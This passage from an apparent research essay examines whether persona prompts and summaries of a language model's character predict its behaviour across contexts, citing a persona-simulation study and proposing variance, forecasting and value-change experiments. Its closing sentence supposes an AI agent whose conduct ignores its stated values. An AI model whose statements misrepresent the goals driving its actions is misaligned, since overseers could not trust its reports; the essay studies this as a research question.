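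Whoever writes the personas also determines how much they differ, which can be misleading, as the November 2026 study shows. Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 simulate the Reddit users with a fixed persona, the same persona plus a mention of the forum, or an identity that changed with the forum, as a person may act as a parent in one place and an employee in another.

| Source of the behaviour | Average share of variation between people |
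|---|---|
| Real users | about 1% |
| Fixed personas | 91% |
| Fixed personas with the forum named | 80% |
| Identities that change with the forum | 29% |

An experiment on fixed personas would therefore seem to support a general summary, mainly because researchers had written one into each prompt. Letting identity change brought the average closer to the real figure, but none of the three methods reproduced how a particular user reacted to a particular forum. Correlations with those individual reactions averaged below 0.03.

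Harry and Feng also offer a proof that fixed personas cannot capture such reactions, however large the model. They divide a person's reaction to a context into a part typical of similar people and a remainder unique to her. They assume that the persona's writer knows nothing about the remainder and that the context reveals nothing about it. Under these assumptions, simulated behaviour can't correlate with the remainder. This follows almost directly, and they acknowledge that the first assumption fails if the writer has watched the person in several contexts. The proof is therefore a reason to doubt summaries that list only traits and demographics, but not summaries with if-then conditions learned from a person's own conduct.

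For the main comparison with people, each model should count once, with its default persona and no special instructions. Researchers should group closely related models, as Blandfort and Pawar did when they kept variants with the same weights from predicting each other. People and models should also face the same items the same number of times. The results for models will still be less certain because the sample is smaller. If a summary correlated at 0.58 with conduct in a new context, the 95% interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.66 for 200 people, but from 0.24 to 0.79 for 25 models.

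In a separate analysis, researchers could give every model the same 30 personas and measure how much of the variance comes from the model, the persona and the combination of the two. If most of it came from the persona, a summary would have to describe the persona rather than the model. If most of it came from the combination, as results for the confident and decisive persona suggest it might, a summary would have to specify both the model and the persona.

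### Which results would favour which hypothesis

| Experiment | General summary | Conditional summary | Situation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance split | Lasting differences between agents are much larger than their shifts between contexts | The shifts are large, and recognisable features of the contexts explain many of them | Contexts move everyone alike, and agents hardly differ otherwise |
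| Forecasting contest | A summary beats the group average, and conditions add nothing | Conditions improve forecasts in the hidden contexts | No summary improves on the situation and the group average |
| Changed value | Conduct moves by a similar amount in every context | Conduct moves only where the condition holds | The statement moves and conduct does not |

Researchers should decide in advance how large an improvement in prediction matters, such as a 5% lower Brier score, because with thousands of model runs even a difference too small to be useful can be statistically significant.

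Some results would fit none of the three hypotheses. An agent's conduct might shift widely and reliably between contexts, yet the shifts might follow no feature that anyone can identify. A forecaster would then need a record of the agent's conduct in the context in question, because a short summary would not be enough. Results from different experiments could also conflict. If changing a stated value had no effect on the agent's conduct, but a summary of past conduct still predicted that conduct best, the agent would have goals that can be summarized from its conduct but not learned from its statements.
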